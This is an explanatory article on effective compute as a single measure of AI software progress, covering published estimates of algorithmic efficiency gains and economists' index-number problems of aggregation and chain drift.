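# Effective compute as a single measure of AI software progress, and the problem of aggregating capital

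## What effective compute is and how improvements are combined into it

Effective compute is a measure of AI progress that combines growth in the computation used to train AI systems with improvements in algorithms and data that reduce the computation needed for the same result. It equals the physical amount of computation multiplied by an estimate of how much more efficient the methods have become. Forecasters use it to project when AI might match human researchers, and to estimate how much of past progress came from added computation rather than better methods.

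Effective compute rests on the assumption that improvements as different as a new network design, a cleaner set of training texts and a method for checking answers can be treated as amounts of one thing. Economists had a similar difficulty measuring looms and warehouses as a single quantity of capital, and they argued about it for decades.

### Training compute, scaling curves and the multiplier

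A current AI model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means running examples through the model and adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). The count usually covers only the run that produced the model itself. If a developer uses a large model to generate training examples for a small one, the small model's count normally leaves out the compute used to train the large one, as a newsletter post from the research group Epoch AI points out.

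Researchers plot performance against the logarithm of training compute, so each equal step along the horizontal axis multiplies compute by the same factor. Performance can mean accuracy on a test or, for language models, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. For models built with the same methods, the points tend to fall on a smooth line called the scaling curve. Better software shifts this curve to the left, because developers can reach a given performance with less compute.

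The compute multiplier measures the size of the shift as the number of times more compute an older method, the reference algorithm, needs to match the new one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, called the same quantity the compute-equivalent gain. Their method compares the performance of two models trained with the same compute C, one the old way and one with the improvement. C′ is the estimated compute the old way would have needed to match the second model's higher performance, and the multiplier is C′/C.

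Effective compute follows directly:

E = A × C

Here C is physical training compute and A is the multiplier. Suppose a new algorithm needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a score that takes the reference algorithm 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Then A is 5, and a developer who trains with the new algorithm on 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Effective compute counts the operations the reference algorithm would have needed, not those the hardware performed, so the figure means little unless the reference algorithm is specified.

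If a second improvement with a multiplier of 2 works as well on top of the first as it did alone, A becomes 10 and E becomes 10²⁵.

Forecasters usually do this calculation in logarithms. An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten, and because log(xy) = log x + log y, adding OOMs is equivalent to multiplying factors. The factor of 5 is about 0.7 OOMs and the factor of 2 is about 0.3, which add up to 1 OOM, or a factor of 10. On the plot, each improvement shifts the curve left by a fixed distance, and the distances add. Adding OOMs, like multiplying factors, is valid only if neither improvement changes the gain from the other, which is easy to forget when working with a column of OOMs.

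### What goes into the multiplier

The most visible changes are to architecture, the arrangement of calculations inside the network. The transformer, which processes the words of a passage in parallel and weighs how relevant each is to the others, replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads one word at a time. To measure the effect of smaller changes, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, swapped components of a small transformer one at a time and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. A newer activation function (a simple non-linear step inside each layer) gave a multiplier of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44.

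The optimiser is the rule that sets how far each parameter moves after each batch of examples. In the same experiments, AdamW, a widely used optimiser that adjusts each parameter's step separately, had a multiplier of 1.67 over the older stochastic gradient descent.

Better data lets a model gain more from each operation. Developers improve data by filtering out junk, adjusting the mix of sources or having other models write new examples. Gundlach and colleagues took a multiplier of up to 3 for data from other people's work, without testing it themselves, and judged it highly uncertain. A related gain comes from splitting a compute budget better between a bigger model and more text. The "Chinchilla" scaling law of 2022 corrected an earlier recipe for that split. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that this correction alone cut the compute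 needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the largest models of the time.

All of that concerns pre-training, the long and expensive phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Post-training is the shorter phase that follows, when developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples or reinforce the answers that human raters prefer. It takes little compute, and its multipliers can be very large but uneven across tasks. Davidson and colleagues worked from published results on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned on human demonstrations and ratings. The fine-tuning used about 0.3% of the original training compute. They estimated its multiplier at more than 3,900 for following instructions and more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, but found no gain on many benchmarks.

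Inference is the running of the finished model. Improvements at this stage can change how people use the model without changing its parameters, for instance by prompting it to reason step by step, or by generating many answers and picking one. Davidson and colleagues gave step-by-step reasoning a multiplier above 9 on many benchmarks, at ten times the running cost. A trained checker that picks the best of 100 candidate solutions got a multiplier above 26 on a mathematics benchmark, at 200 times the running cost. The multipliers exclude these running costs, which the paper lists in a separate column. The paper also warns that a multiplier of 5 on one benchmark does not mean a technique is as useful overall as five times the training compute, since extra training tends to help with nearly all tasks, while a tool such as a calculator helps mainly with arithmetic.

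Effective compute counted in FLOP misses some real improvements. Flash Attention, a faster way of carrying out one of the transformer's main steps, has a multiplier of 1 even though it saves time and energy, because it leaves the number of operations unchanged, as Gundlach and colleagues note.

### From an image classifier to a factor of 7.5 million

The practice of multiplying these quantities together goes back to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI. They wanted to measure algorithmic progress without having to judge how much an extra point of accuracy was worth, so they held performance constant. The target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier whose success in 2012 started the wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right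 label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained open-source versions of later designs until each matched that accuracy, and counted the operations this took.

By 2019 the count had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical trend in chip improvement, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same years.

Hernandez and Brown split the 44-fold gain into two parts. EfficientNet, the 2019 design, needed 22 times fewer passes through the photographs than AlexNet, and each pass took half as many operations. GoogLeNet, an earlier design, needed 11 times fewer passes, but each pass took more than two and a half times as many operations, so the net gain was 4.3-fold. The two parts multiply because total operations equal passes times operations per pass. Gains from separately invented techniques need not multiply, and Hernandez and Brown cautioned that they may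 combine in ways that are hard to predict.

The figure of 44 is also less certain than it looks. AlexNet was already very close to its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if training had stopped there, the same method would have given 30. Making the later networks' training steps shrink more smoothly often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

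An earlier OpenAI analysis had found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Hernandez and Brown multiplied this by their 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 and got a 7.5-million-fold increase in "effective training compute". In OOMs, this is 5.5 plus 1.4, or 6.9. Effective compute was meant to measure how much more expensive it would have been to match the models of 2018 by simply scaling up those of 2012, with more compute, parameters and data and a little tuning.

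The factor of 300,000 came from the biggest experiments in the field, which by then included systems for playing Go, while the factor of 25 came from training image classifiers to a standard set in 2012. Hernandez and Brown knew this, and they called the calculation more speculative than the rest of the paper and described the two trends as "somehow multiplicative". They also thought 25 was probably too low, partly because machine translation had shown a 61-fold gain in three years, and partly because their method could not count the progress that first made a capability possible.

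Later work replaced the single threshold with a statistical fit. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, argued that a bar as low as AlexNet's tends to understate progress, and estimated instead how performance depends on compute and on the calendar year together. Ho and colleagues carried the approach over to language models. They started from the Chinchilla law, in which the loss L depends on the number of parameters N and the number of words or word-pieces in the training data D:

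L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

L₀ is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and a, b, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues model the effectiveness of each parameter and each piece of data as growing exponentially from a reference year, which gives an effective N and an effective D. Physical training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute is roughly six times the product of effective N and effective D, and its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. If parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12 months, effective compute from software alone would double every 8 months.

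This method uses no list of individual improvements. The fit attributes to software any gain associated with a model's date rather than with its size or data. A can therefore be estimated either as the product of measured multipliers or as the gain that remains after accounting for physical inputs, and the two estimates need not agree.

### Aschenbrenner's sum

The best-known calculation of this sort is in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He argued that AI systems able to do the work of an AI researcher were "strikingly plausible" by 2027. His method, which he called counting the OOMs (orders of magnitude), was to add up the gains between GPT-2 and GPT-4 and ask whether the next four years would bring as many again.

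| | GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Total, "base" effective compute | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess 5 |
| "Unhobbling" | outside the total | outside the total |

Only the first two rows are included in the sum. If algorithms supply 2 of the best guess of 5, hardware has to supply the other 3. Aschenbrenner called 3 from hardware plausible, but the figure he called very likely was 2.

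The efficiency row covers changes that make a better base model, meaning the model as it comes out of pre-training. Aschenbrenner took a trend of about half an OOM a year from the studies of image classifiers and language models, and supported it with particular cases such as Chinchilla scaling, which he put at a factor of 3 or more. He also cited the cost of getting about half the problems right on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, which he said had fallen by nearly 3 OOMs in under two years. In his notes, he multiplied a 20-fold fall from Google's Minerva to GPT-4 by a 30-fold fall from GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gives 600. These are costs of running a model, and he granted that they may not correspond to savings in training. He used them to show that fast progress was possible and left them out of the total.

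He used "unhobbling" to mean fixing the obvious ways in which a base model is held back. It covers training on human feedback, step-by-step reasoning, tools, longer inputs, and scaffolding programs that let a model plan and check its own work. He first promised to track these gains in effective compute too. He cited a multiplier above 10 for step-by-step reasoning on mathematics and, based on a study of the board game Hex, speculated that 4 OOMs more computation while answering might be worth 3 OOMs of pre-training. He later conceded that such gains are hard to put on the same scale, and left them out.

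That was the careful choice, but it means the sum covers less than it seems to. By his own account, the 5 OOMs produce a smarter chatbot, and the step from there to something like a remote colleague comes from the improvements in the row with no number.

### Effective compute inside forecasting models

Aschenbrenner used effective compute to tally progress, but forecasting models also use it in their calculations. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "bio anchors" report estimated how much training compute a transformative AI system would need. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, says that Cotra's report converted expected algorithmic progress into equivalent increases in compute. Tom Davidson's 2023 report on AI takeoff for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined effective compute as software times physical compute. In his illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software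 might be worth ten with 2020 software. His model represented all algorithmic progress this way.

In Davidson's model, the share of research tasks that AI can automate depends on effective compute. Automation speeds up research, research improves software, and better software raises effective compute again. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the same feedback loop, estimates that software could still become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient after AI has taken over AI research. It equates this with 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate, since effective compute for training has been growing about tenfold a year.

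A tally requires only that a tenfold gain from new chips and a tenfold gain from cleaner data be comparable in size, but a model like Davidson's requires them to be interchangeable. Each must automate the same share of tasks and bring the next improvement equally close. Ten small improvements must also have the same effects as one large improvement whose size equals their product. This raises the question of when unlike improvements can be treated as a single quantity.

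## The case for using one number

Forecasters who use effective compute know that a network design and a cleaner dataset are different things. In the standard picture, better software shifts the scaling curve to the left without changing its shape. Epoch AI's newsletter post on software progress calls this picture oversimplified but still uses it. The case for a single number is mostly practical, since it has several uses that a list of techniques can't serve.

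### What the number is for

Researchers could check a multiplier by training the reference algorithm with that many times more compute. The experiment may be too expensive to run, but few quantities in long-range forecasting are as well defined.

The multiplier also gives different kinds of innovation a common measure. An optimiser and a filter for web text share no natural unit, but both can be measured by the FLOP they save in reaching a given score. A laboratory needs this comparison to decide where to put its researchers, as does anyone asking whether software or chips contributed more to recent models.

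A growth model needs a state variable, a quantity that research adds to and that carries over from one year to the next. A single number can be projected by extending its growth rate, whereas modelling each technique separately would require equations for techniques that haven't been invented yet. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a calculator for the arrival of transformative AI, starts from a rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (a factor of 2.5), with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775. The rate comes from image classifiers, so a second parameter adjusts for how far progress towards transformative AI might differ.

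Finally, an approximation can be wrong and still be good enough. Some evidence for this comes from the measurement of performance. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. They modelled each result as

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. They conceded that no single number really captures capability and said they chose one for simplicity.

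The single score worked fairly well, explaining on average 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% on those with more than 40. The errors followed a pattern, with several Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. These errors are probably acceptable to a forecaster who cares about the general level of AI. But while the results are evidence that one number can describe what models can do, they don't show that one number can describe everything that improves them, because very different causes can raise the same score.

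### Fitting compute, date and performance together

There are two main ways to estimate the rate of software progress from existing models. The first is to fit an equation relating performance to both compute and release date. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 with the modified Chinchilla law described earlier, using about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by loss on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text.

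The calculation is easiest to follow for data alone. Let β be the exponent that sets how fast the data part of the loss shrinks as developers add data, and let g be the yearly rate at which that part shrinks when the amount of data stays the same. A year of software progress is then equivalent to multiplying the data by e^(g/β). The central estimates were g = 0.036 and β = 0.040, so a year of progress was equivalent to having about 2.5 times as much data. The overall rate is the sum of g/β and the corresponding rate for parameters, which is calculated the same way.

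Ho and colleagues estimated by this method that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is the source of the often-quoted figure of 3× a year, rounded up from 2.7. They tried around 90 versions of the equation, and the ten that best predicted the losses of models left out of the fit gave a median halving time of 7.8 months.

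They then extended the trend over 2014 to 2023 and got a software gain of about 22,000-fold. Physical compute had grown about a million-fold, so effective compute had grown about 22 billion-fold, with hardware and spending contributing a little under 60% of the orders of magnitude. The 22,000-fold gain is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues noted that they observed no saving of even 10,000-fold in their data. Small errors in the halving time also compound, so over ten years the two ends of the confidence interval imply gains of about 340-fold and 100 million-fold.

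The best technical argument for the aggregate is that this fit estimated the total more precisely than its parts. It was not possible to tell from the data whether software had made better use of parameters or of training text. Neither rate on its own differed significantly from zero, and a higher estimate of one came with a lower estimate of the other. Their combined effect was much steadier.

The same weakness makes the data a poor test of whether the total behaves like a single quantity. Some versions of the equation let the scaling exponents change over time, which would make a multiplier depend on scale. These versions predicted the held-out models nearly as well as the preferred version did.

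Ho, Denain and colleagues replaced loss with their capability score and used a simpler equation:

C = k log F + b

F is training compute, k is how much extra compute raises capability, and b is the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from models that shared a training recipe and differed in size. These were three families from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), with four models each, and the average k was 0.168. Subtracting k log F from each model's capability gives b. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the compute needed for a given capability fell about 6-fold a year.

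That central figure depends heavily on twelve models. The rate is 4× a year with k from LLaMA 2 alone and 20× with k from LLaMA 3.1. The full range across the families is 1× to 50×. Tracking the models with the best software at each date, instead of the most capable ones, gave 9×. An ordinary regression on compute and date together, without a separate step for k, gave 20× (95% interval 7× to 40×).

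### Following one level of performance

The second method fixes a level of performance and tracks the least compute needed to reach it over time, so it needs no equation for how performance depends on compute. Hernandez and Brown did this by experiment, but researchers studying language models usually have to rely on models that companies have already released.

The most detailed recent example is *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher took compute estimates mainly from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For a threshold of 20 points, Scher listed every model that scored at least 20, in order of release, and kept each one that used less compute than all the earlier ones. Eight models remained, and a straight line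 fitted to the logarithm of their compute fell by 0.93 OOMs a year, a factor of 8.6.

Repeating this at other thresholds gave a median of 16× a year. An average of the slopes, weighted by Scher's judgement, gave 57×, which is the "60×" in the title. Scher's overall guess was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Some of the individual slopes are implausibly steep. The compute needed to score 45 points fell about 30,000-fold a year, but that estimate rests on six models released within seven months. The first was xAI's Grok 3, which used a very large training run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute, but nobody had invented an improvement of that size in a week. A commenter suspected that Grok 3 and another very large model, Llama 3.1-405B, were driving the whole result, but withdrew the claim after Scher reran the analysis without them. The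 weighted average dropped to 44× while the median stayed at 16×, so the median is the safer figure.

Ho, Denain and colleagues had run nearly the same analysis as a check on their main one. Across ten bands of capability, the rate ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of 10×, and they considered the method quite unreliable. The estimate depends on the capability level chosen as well as the models. A threshold as low as AlexNet's understates software progress. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that a threshold that is hard to reach does the opposite, making software seem to explain almost everything, because early models might have needed arbitrarily large amounts of compute to reach it.

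This may also be the wrong thing to measure. Scher separates catch-up, the fall in compute needed to reach a level some model has already reached, from progress at the frontier, meaning how much further the best models could go on the same compute. Catch-up can be faster because followers can train on the leading model's output. Epoch AI's newsletter post similarly notes that distillation, the training of a smaller model to imitate a larger one, reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability but doesn't raise capability beyond the larger model's. Effective compute, as Hernandez and Brown defined it, concerns the frontier, so Scher's 16× or 57× shouldn't be used directly in that calculation.

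In the newsletter post, the writer guesses 10× a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The writer adds that this guess might change from day to day.

| Source | Method | Annual fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical fit to loss, pre-training only | about 3× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95% interval) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Slope from model families, then software quality | 6× | 1× to 50× |
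| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Regression on compute and date | 20× | 7× to 40× (95% interval) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Fixed capability | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× |
| Scher | Fixed capability, catch-up | 16× (median), 57× (weighted) | 2× to 30,000× across thresholds |
| Epoch AI newsletter | Judgement, all training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80% interval) |

### When laboratories differ in the same year

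The 2024 statistical fit assigns the same software quality to all models from the same date, which would mean that a university group in 2023 was as efficient as a leading laboratory. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that this can badly bias the result, because laboratories choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their software is.

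If the laboratories with the most data also have the best software, their models do well for both reasons, but the fit accounts only for the data and attributes the whole advantage to it. The estimate of β is then too high, which makes the estimated rate of progress, g/β, too low. So if better-funded laboratories have better software, as seems natural, the published rate is an underestimate.

The bias can also run the other way. A laboratory with much better software might lead the field with a modest amount of data and have no reason to buy more. Large datasets would then tend to go with weaker software, β would come out too low, and the fit would overstate progress. Whitfill doesn't claim to know which effect is stronger in general, but offers one piece of evidence for overstatement: experiments that hold the software fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04.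 As a first approximation, that makes their growth rate about nine times too high.

The correction divides the logarithmic growth rate by nine, so it has a larger effect than it may seem to. Dividing a growth factor of 3× a year by nine would make no sense, since it would mean software was getting worse. Applied to the data estimate above, the correction reduces a 2.5-fold annual gain to about 10%. If parameter efficiency needed the same correction, the halving time would rise from 8.4 months to more than six years. Whitfill stressed that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

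Ho and colleagues had already offered one. About 80% of their models with known compute fell between roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and over most of that range scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes. They also found that loss was roughly inversely proportional to the twentieth root of compute, close to the result Kaplan and colleagues got in OpenAI's 2020 scaling experiments. Those experiments also held the training method largely fixed, so a low exponent isn't by itself a sign of selection. This makes the full factor of nine hard to believe, but a smaller correction is still quite possible.

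Whitfill also simulated software improving by 45% a year, using the real dataset sizes and dates but invented losses. The fit returned 16.5% a year when data and hidden software quality had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume, but even a moderate correlation in either direction is enough to make the estimate badly wrong.

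The two-step method in the Rosetta Stone paper addresses part of this problem. Models in one family share a recipe, so the researchers can't mistake better software for the effect of more compute when they estimate k. Their figures also allow a rough check on the size of the bias. The ordinary regression, which lacks this protection, gave 20× a year and implies a k of about 0.12, compared with 0.168 from the families. This lower k fits Whitfill's second story, which predicts a slope that is too low. In logarithms, though, 20× is only 1.7 times as fast as 6×, far less than nine times. The check is weak because the LLaMA 3.1 family on its own also gives a k of 0.12.

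Tracking a fixed level of performance avoids the exponent and therefore this bias. The estimate still depends on which laboratories trained a small, efficient model, and on whether the first model to reach that level wasted compute. Whitfill thinks the problem affects almost every estimate based on models that companies chose to build. The proposed remedies are to run experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or to study an outside event that changed how much compute laboratories had but not their software.

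### What the agreement is worth

In Epoch AI's newsletter post, a writer who helped produce the 2024 estimate calls Whitfill's argument potentially devastating for it, but still defends a rate of several times a year. Different approaches all allow for rates that fast, and the writer doubts this is a coincidence. The writer also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that was trained with about the same compute but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That comparison suggests a rate of 2× to 5× a year. Whitfill also arrived at 3× in a separate statistical study with Snodin and Becker.

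This is a decent argument that software has been cutting the compute needed for a given result several-fold a year, but it would be stronger if the estimates were more independent. Several draw on Epoch AI's data, and most concern the same few dozen well-known models. The intervals in the newsletter post's survey of pre-training run from about 1.1× to 300× a year, and ranges that wide are almost certain to overlap.

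Different quantities can also change at similar rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first is the trend in training compute from Ho and colleagues. The second comes from a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The third, from a study of prices by Gundlach and colleagues, measures how fast the cost of running a model falls when the effect of cheaper hardware is excluded. Training a model and running it are different activities, so similar rates are no evidence that both reflect the same quantity.

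A better test is whether the rate is the same at every level of capability, as it should be if software is a single factor multiplying compute. Of the twelve thresholds for which Scher could calculate a slope, seven gave rates between about 9× and 26× a year, and the other five ranged from 2× to 30,000×. This spread is roughly what we would expect from a common rate measured with very noisy data, but also from several different rates.

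Even if the two methods agreed perfectly, they wouldn't show whether one tenfold gain is interchangeable with another, because both measure only a total. Any set of improvements saves some amount of compute at a given level of performance, so both methods would produce a number even if every improvement depended on the others or worked only for large models. To find out whether gains are interchangeable, researchers have to study the improvements separately.

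## The index-number view: a useful figure that depends on its base

Economists who track living costs or national output also summarise many unlike changes in a single figure, called an index number. They have long known that two sensible index numbers can give different results for the same facts. On the index-number view, effective compute is a legitimate measurement, but its size depends on the base, the situation a researcher picks as the standard of comparison.

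### Old prices and new prices

O'Donnell (2026) gives an example in *Proper Quantity Indexes for Coherent Productivity Comparisons*. Firm A makes one unit each of two goods and sells both for $1. Firm B uses the same inputs to make four units of the first good and one of the second, and sells them for $4 and $1 per unit. At A's prices, A's output is worth $2 and B's $5, so B produces 2.5 times as much. At B's prices, the values are $5 and $17, so B produces 3.4 times as much.

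A Laspeyres index weights quantities by the prices at the starting point, and a Paasche index weights them by the prices at the end point. Diewert and Shimizu (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, call the two formulas equally plausible and suggest an evenly weighted average for anyone who needs a single answer.

The American economist Irving Fisher favoured the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two, which here is 2.92. The change measured from A to B, multiplied by the change measured from B back to A, should equal 1. Fisher's formula passes this time reversal test, but an arithmetic mean generally doesn't.

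The Törnqvist index instead weights each good by its share of value. It raises each good's quantity ratio to the power of that good's average share and multiplies the results. The first good makes up 50% of the value of A's output and 94% of B's, an average of 72%. Its quantity rose fourfold and the other good's didn't change, so the index is 4^0.72, or 2.72.

The choice can matter a lot in real data. Diewert (2026), in *On the Theory and Practice of Proper Indexes*, used 15 categories of spending to calculate how much more American consumers bought in 2025 than in 2000. They bought 2.00 times as much at 2000 prices and 1.75 times as much at 2025 prices. Most of the gap comes from recreational goods. Americans bought more than nine times as many of them, while their price fell by two-thirds, so this growth adds much more to the total at 2000 prices than at 2025 prices. Fisher's formula gives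 1.87.

In 1976 Diewert found a theoretical reason to prefer formulas like Fisher's. Suppose that several inputs, in quantities q₁, q₂ and so on, really do combine into one aggregate:

f(q) = √(Σ aᵢⱼ qᵢ qⱼ)

The sum runs over every pair of inputs, and the constants aᵢⱼ describe how well one input substitutes for another. A firm that minimises its costs buys each input until the input's price reflects what one more unit adds to f. Fisher's formula can therefore recover the growth of f exactly from the firm's prices and quantities, without estimates of the constants. Near any given point, this f can also closely approximate any smooth aggregate that doubles when all inputs double. Diewert called an index superlative if it is exact for a function this flexible. The Törnqvist index is also superlative, but for a different form of f.

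The result depends on the assumption that the aggregate exists. Diewert lists this among the assumptions that may not hold, along with cost-minimising behaviour at given prices.

### A cost-of-living index for algorithms

Nobody sells optimisers and data filters by the unit, so there are no prices to put into these formulas. The compute multiplier is more like two other indexes, which compare the cost of reaching a fixed result.

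The Soviet economist Alexander Konüs proposed one of them in 1924. His cost-of-living index is the least a household must spend at the new prices to reach a given standard of living, divided by the least it had to spend at the old prices to reach the same standard. For the multiplier, we can put a test score in place of the standard of living, a training method in place of the prices, and FLOP in place of money. Let F(s) be the least compute with which a method reaches score s. Then the multiplier is

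M(s) = F_old(s) / F_new(s)

This is the reciprocal of a Konüs index, so a fall in the compute required shows up as a gain. It also matches the compute-equivalent gain of Davidson and colleagues, whose C is F_new(s) and whose C′ is F_old(s), where s is the improved model's score.

A Konüs index usually depends on the standard of living. If rice doubles in price and air fares halve, living costs rise for a poor household and may fall for a rich one. The index is the same for everyone only if preferences are homothetic, meaning that rich and poor households facing the same prices divide their budgets in the same proportions. Minimum spending is then the product of a factor that depends only on prices and a factor that depends only on the standard of living, and the standard-of-living factor cancels out of the ratio. Similarly, M(s) is the same at every score only if F(s) is the product of a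 factor that depends only on the method and a factor that depends only on the score.

The Malmquist productivity index, which Caves, Christensen and Diewert introduced in 1982, leads to the same condition, starting from production. Färe and Zelenyuk (2020), in *On Fisher Aggregation of Multi-factor Productivity Indexes*, define its input-based version with a distance function D(y, x), the largest number by which a producer could divide the inputs x and still make the output y. If compute is the only input, D is the compute a developer used divided by the minimum needed for the same output. The index compares D for a new model with D for an old one, with both measured against the same technology.

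That technology can be the old one or the new one. If neither developer wasted any compute, the index is 1/M, where M is the multiplier at the new model's score if the base is the old technology, and at the old model's score if the base is the new technology. An improvement appears as a value below 1. Choosing a base for the Malmquist index therefore amounts to choosing the score at which to measure the multiplier.

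Färe and Zelenyuk find that the two bases agree in general only under forms of homotheticity and Hicks neutrality, which they consider very restrictive. Technical change is Hicks-neutral when it reduces the inputs needed for production without changing their relative usefulness. When compute is the only input, there is no input mix, so the condition requires only that the multiplier be the same at every score. The scaling curve then shifts left without changing shape.

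The choice of base can even determine whether an index shows improvement or decline. Färe and Zelenyuk calculated related productivity indexes from data on national economies. Austria, Denmark, New Zealand and the United States had improved substantially when the earlier technology was the base, but had stood still or declined when the later one was.

### Two improvements that swap places

A made-up test makes the problem concrete. The score S of each method depends on its training compute C:

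- old method: S = 2(log₁₀ C − 18)
- method P: S = 2(log₁₀ C − 18) + 2
- method Q: S = 3(log₁₀ C − 19)

P adds two points at every amount of compute. Q starts lower but gains three points from each tenfold increase in compute, compared with two for the old method.

| Training compute | Old method's score | P: score and multiplier | Q: score and multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 8 | 10, worth 10× | 9, worth 3.2× |
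| 10²³ FLOP | 10 | 12, worth 10× | 12, worth 10× |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 12 | 14, worth 10× | 15, worth 32× |

The old method would need 10^25.5 FLOP to score 15, about 32 times the 10^24 FLOP that Q used, so Q's last multiplier is about 32. In general, Q's multiplier at a score of s is 10^(s/6 − 1), which rises with s and is below 1 for scores under 6.

A laboratory that tests both ideas with 10²² FLOP will prefer P, and one that tests them with 10²⁴ FLOP will prefer Q, and each will be right at its own scale. An improvement that changes the slope of the curve is enough to make such a reversal possible. Gundlach and colleagues measured multipliers in language models and found that they depend on scale and on the reference algorithm.

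The Laspeyres and Paasche problem appears here even at a single amount of compute. With 10²⁴ FLOP, the old method scores 12 and Q scores 15. Q's compute saving is 32× at a score of 15 but only 10× at a score of 12, which Q could have reached with 10²³ FLOP. Fisher's remedy would be to report the geometric mean, about 18×. This figure treats the two methods evenly and passes the time reversal test, but it isn't the saving at either score.

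P has none of these difficulties. Its multiplier is 10 at every score, so the Laspeyres, Paasche and Fisher approaches all give the same result.

### Chains, and why the route matters

Old weights become less relevant over time. Fisher wrote in 1922, in a passage that Färe and Zelenyuk quote, that nobody could justify using the same weights to compare 1913 with 1914, with 1776 and with the Stone Age. Many statistical agencies now use a chain index. They compare each year only with the year before, using up-to-date weights, and multiply the resulting ratios together. David Champernowne proposed a chain index for capital in the 1950s.

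AI developers do something similar when they test each idea against their current method instead of a classifier from 2012. Suppose a later method, R, builds on Q with a further 10× gain at every scale, so that its score is 3(log₁₀ C − 18). A developer with 10²⁴ FLOP measures a 32× gain from the old method to Q and a 10× gain from Q to R, which multiply to about 320×. But R scores 18 with that much compute, and the old method would need 10²⁷ FLOP to match it, so the direct comparison gives 1,000×.

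Nobody has made an arithmetical mistake. The first link measured Q's advantage at a score of 15, where it is 32×, while the direct comparison concerns a score of 18, where Q's advantage is 100×. If we hold the score fixed, the middle term cancels and the chain is exact:

(F_old / F_Q) × (F_Q / F_R) = F_old / F_R

At a score of 15 this gives 32 × 10, or about 320×. At 18 it gives 100 × 10, or 1,000×. The discrepancy appears because the developer held compute fixed instead, so each new method raised the score at which the next comparison took place. Developers naturally do this, since they have a given amount of hardware and want the best model it can produce.

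The chained total also depends on the order of events, even when the starting and final models are the same. A developer might start with the old method and 10²² FLOP and end with Q and 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer adopts Q first, the chain shows 3.2× for software and then 100× for hardware, a total of about 320×. If the hardware comes first, the chain shows 100× for hardware and then 32× for software, a total of about 3,200×.

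Statisticians call this accumulated error chain drift. The clearest sign is a chained index that doesn't return to 1 when everything else has returned to where it began. In the example, a developer could scale up, adopt Q, and then return to the start by the other route. The developer would be back with the original model, but measured effective compute would have risen tenfold. In consumer price indexes, Diewert and Shimizu attribute chain drift to sales and seasonal swings, which make prices and quantities bounce.

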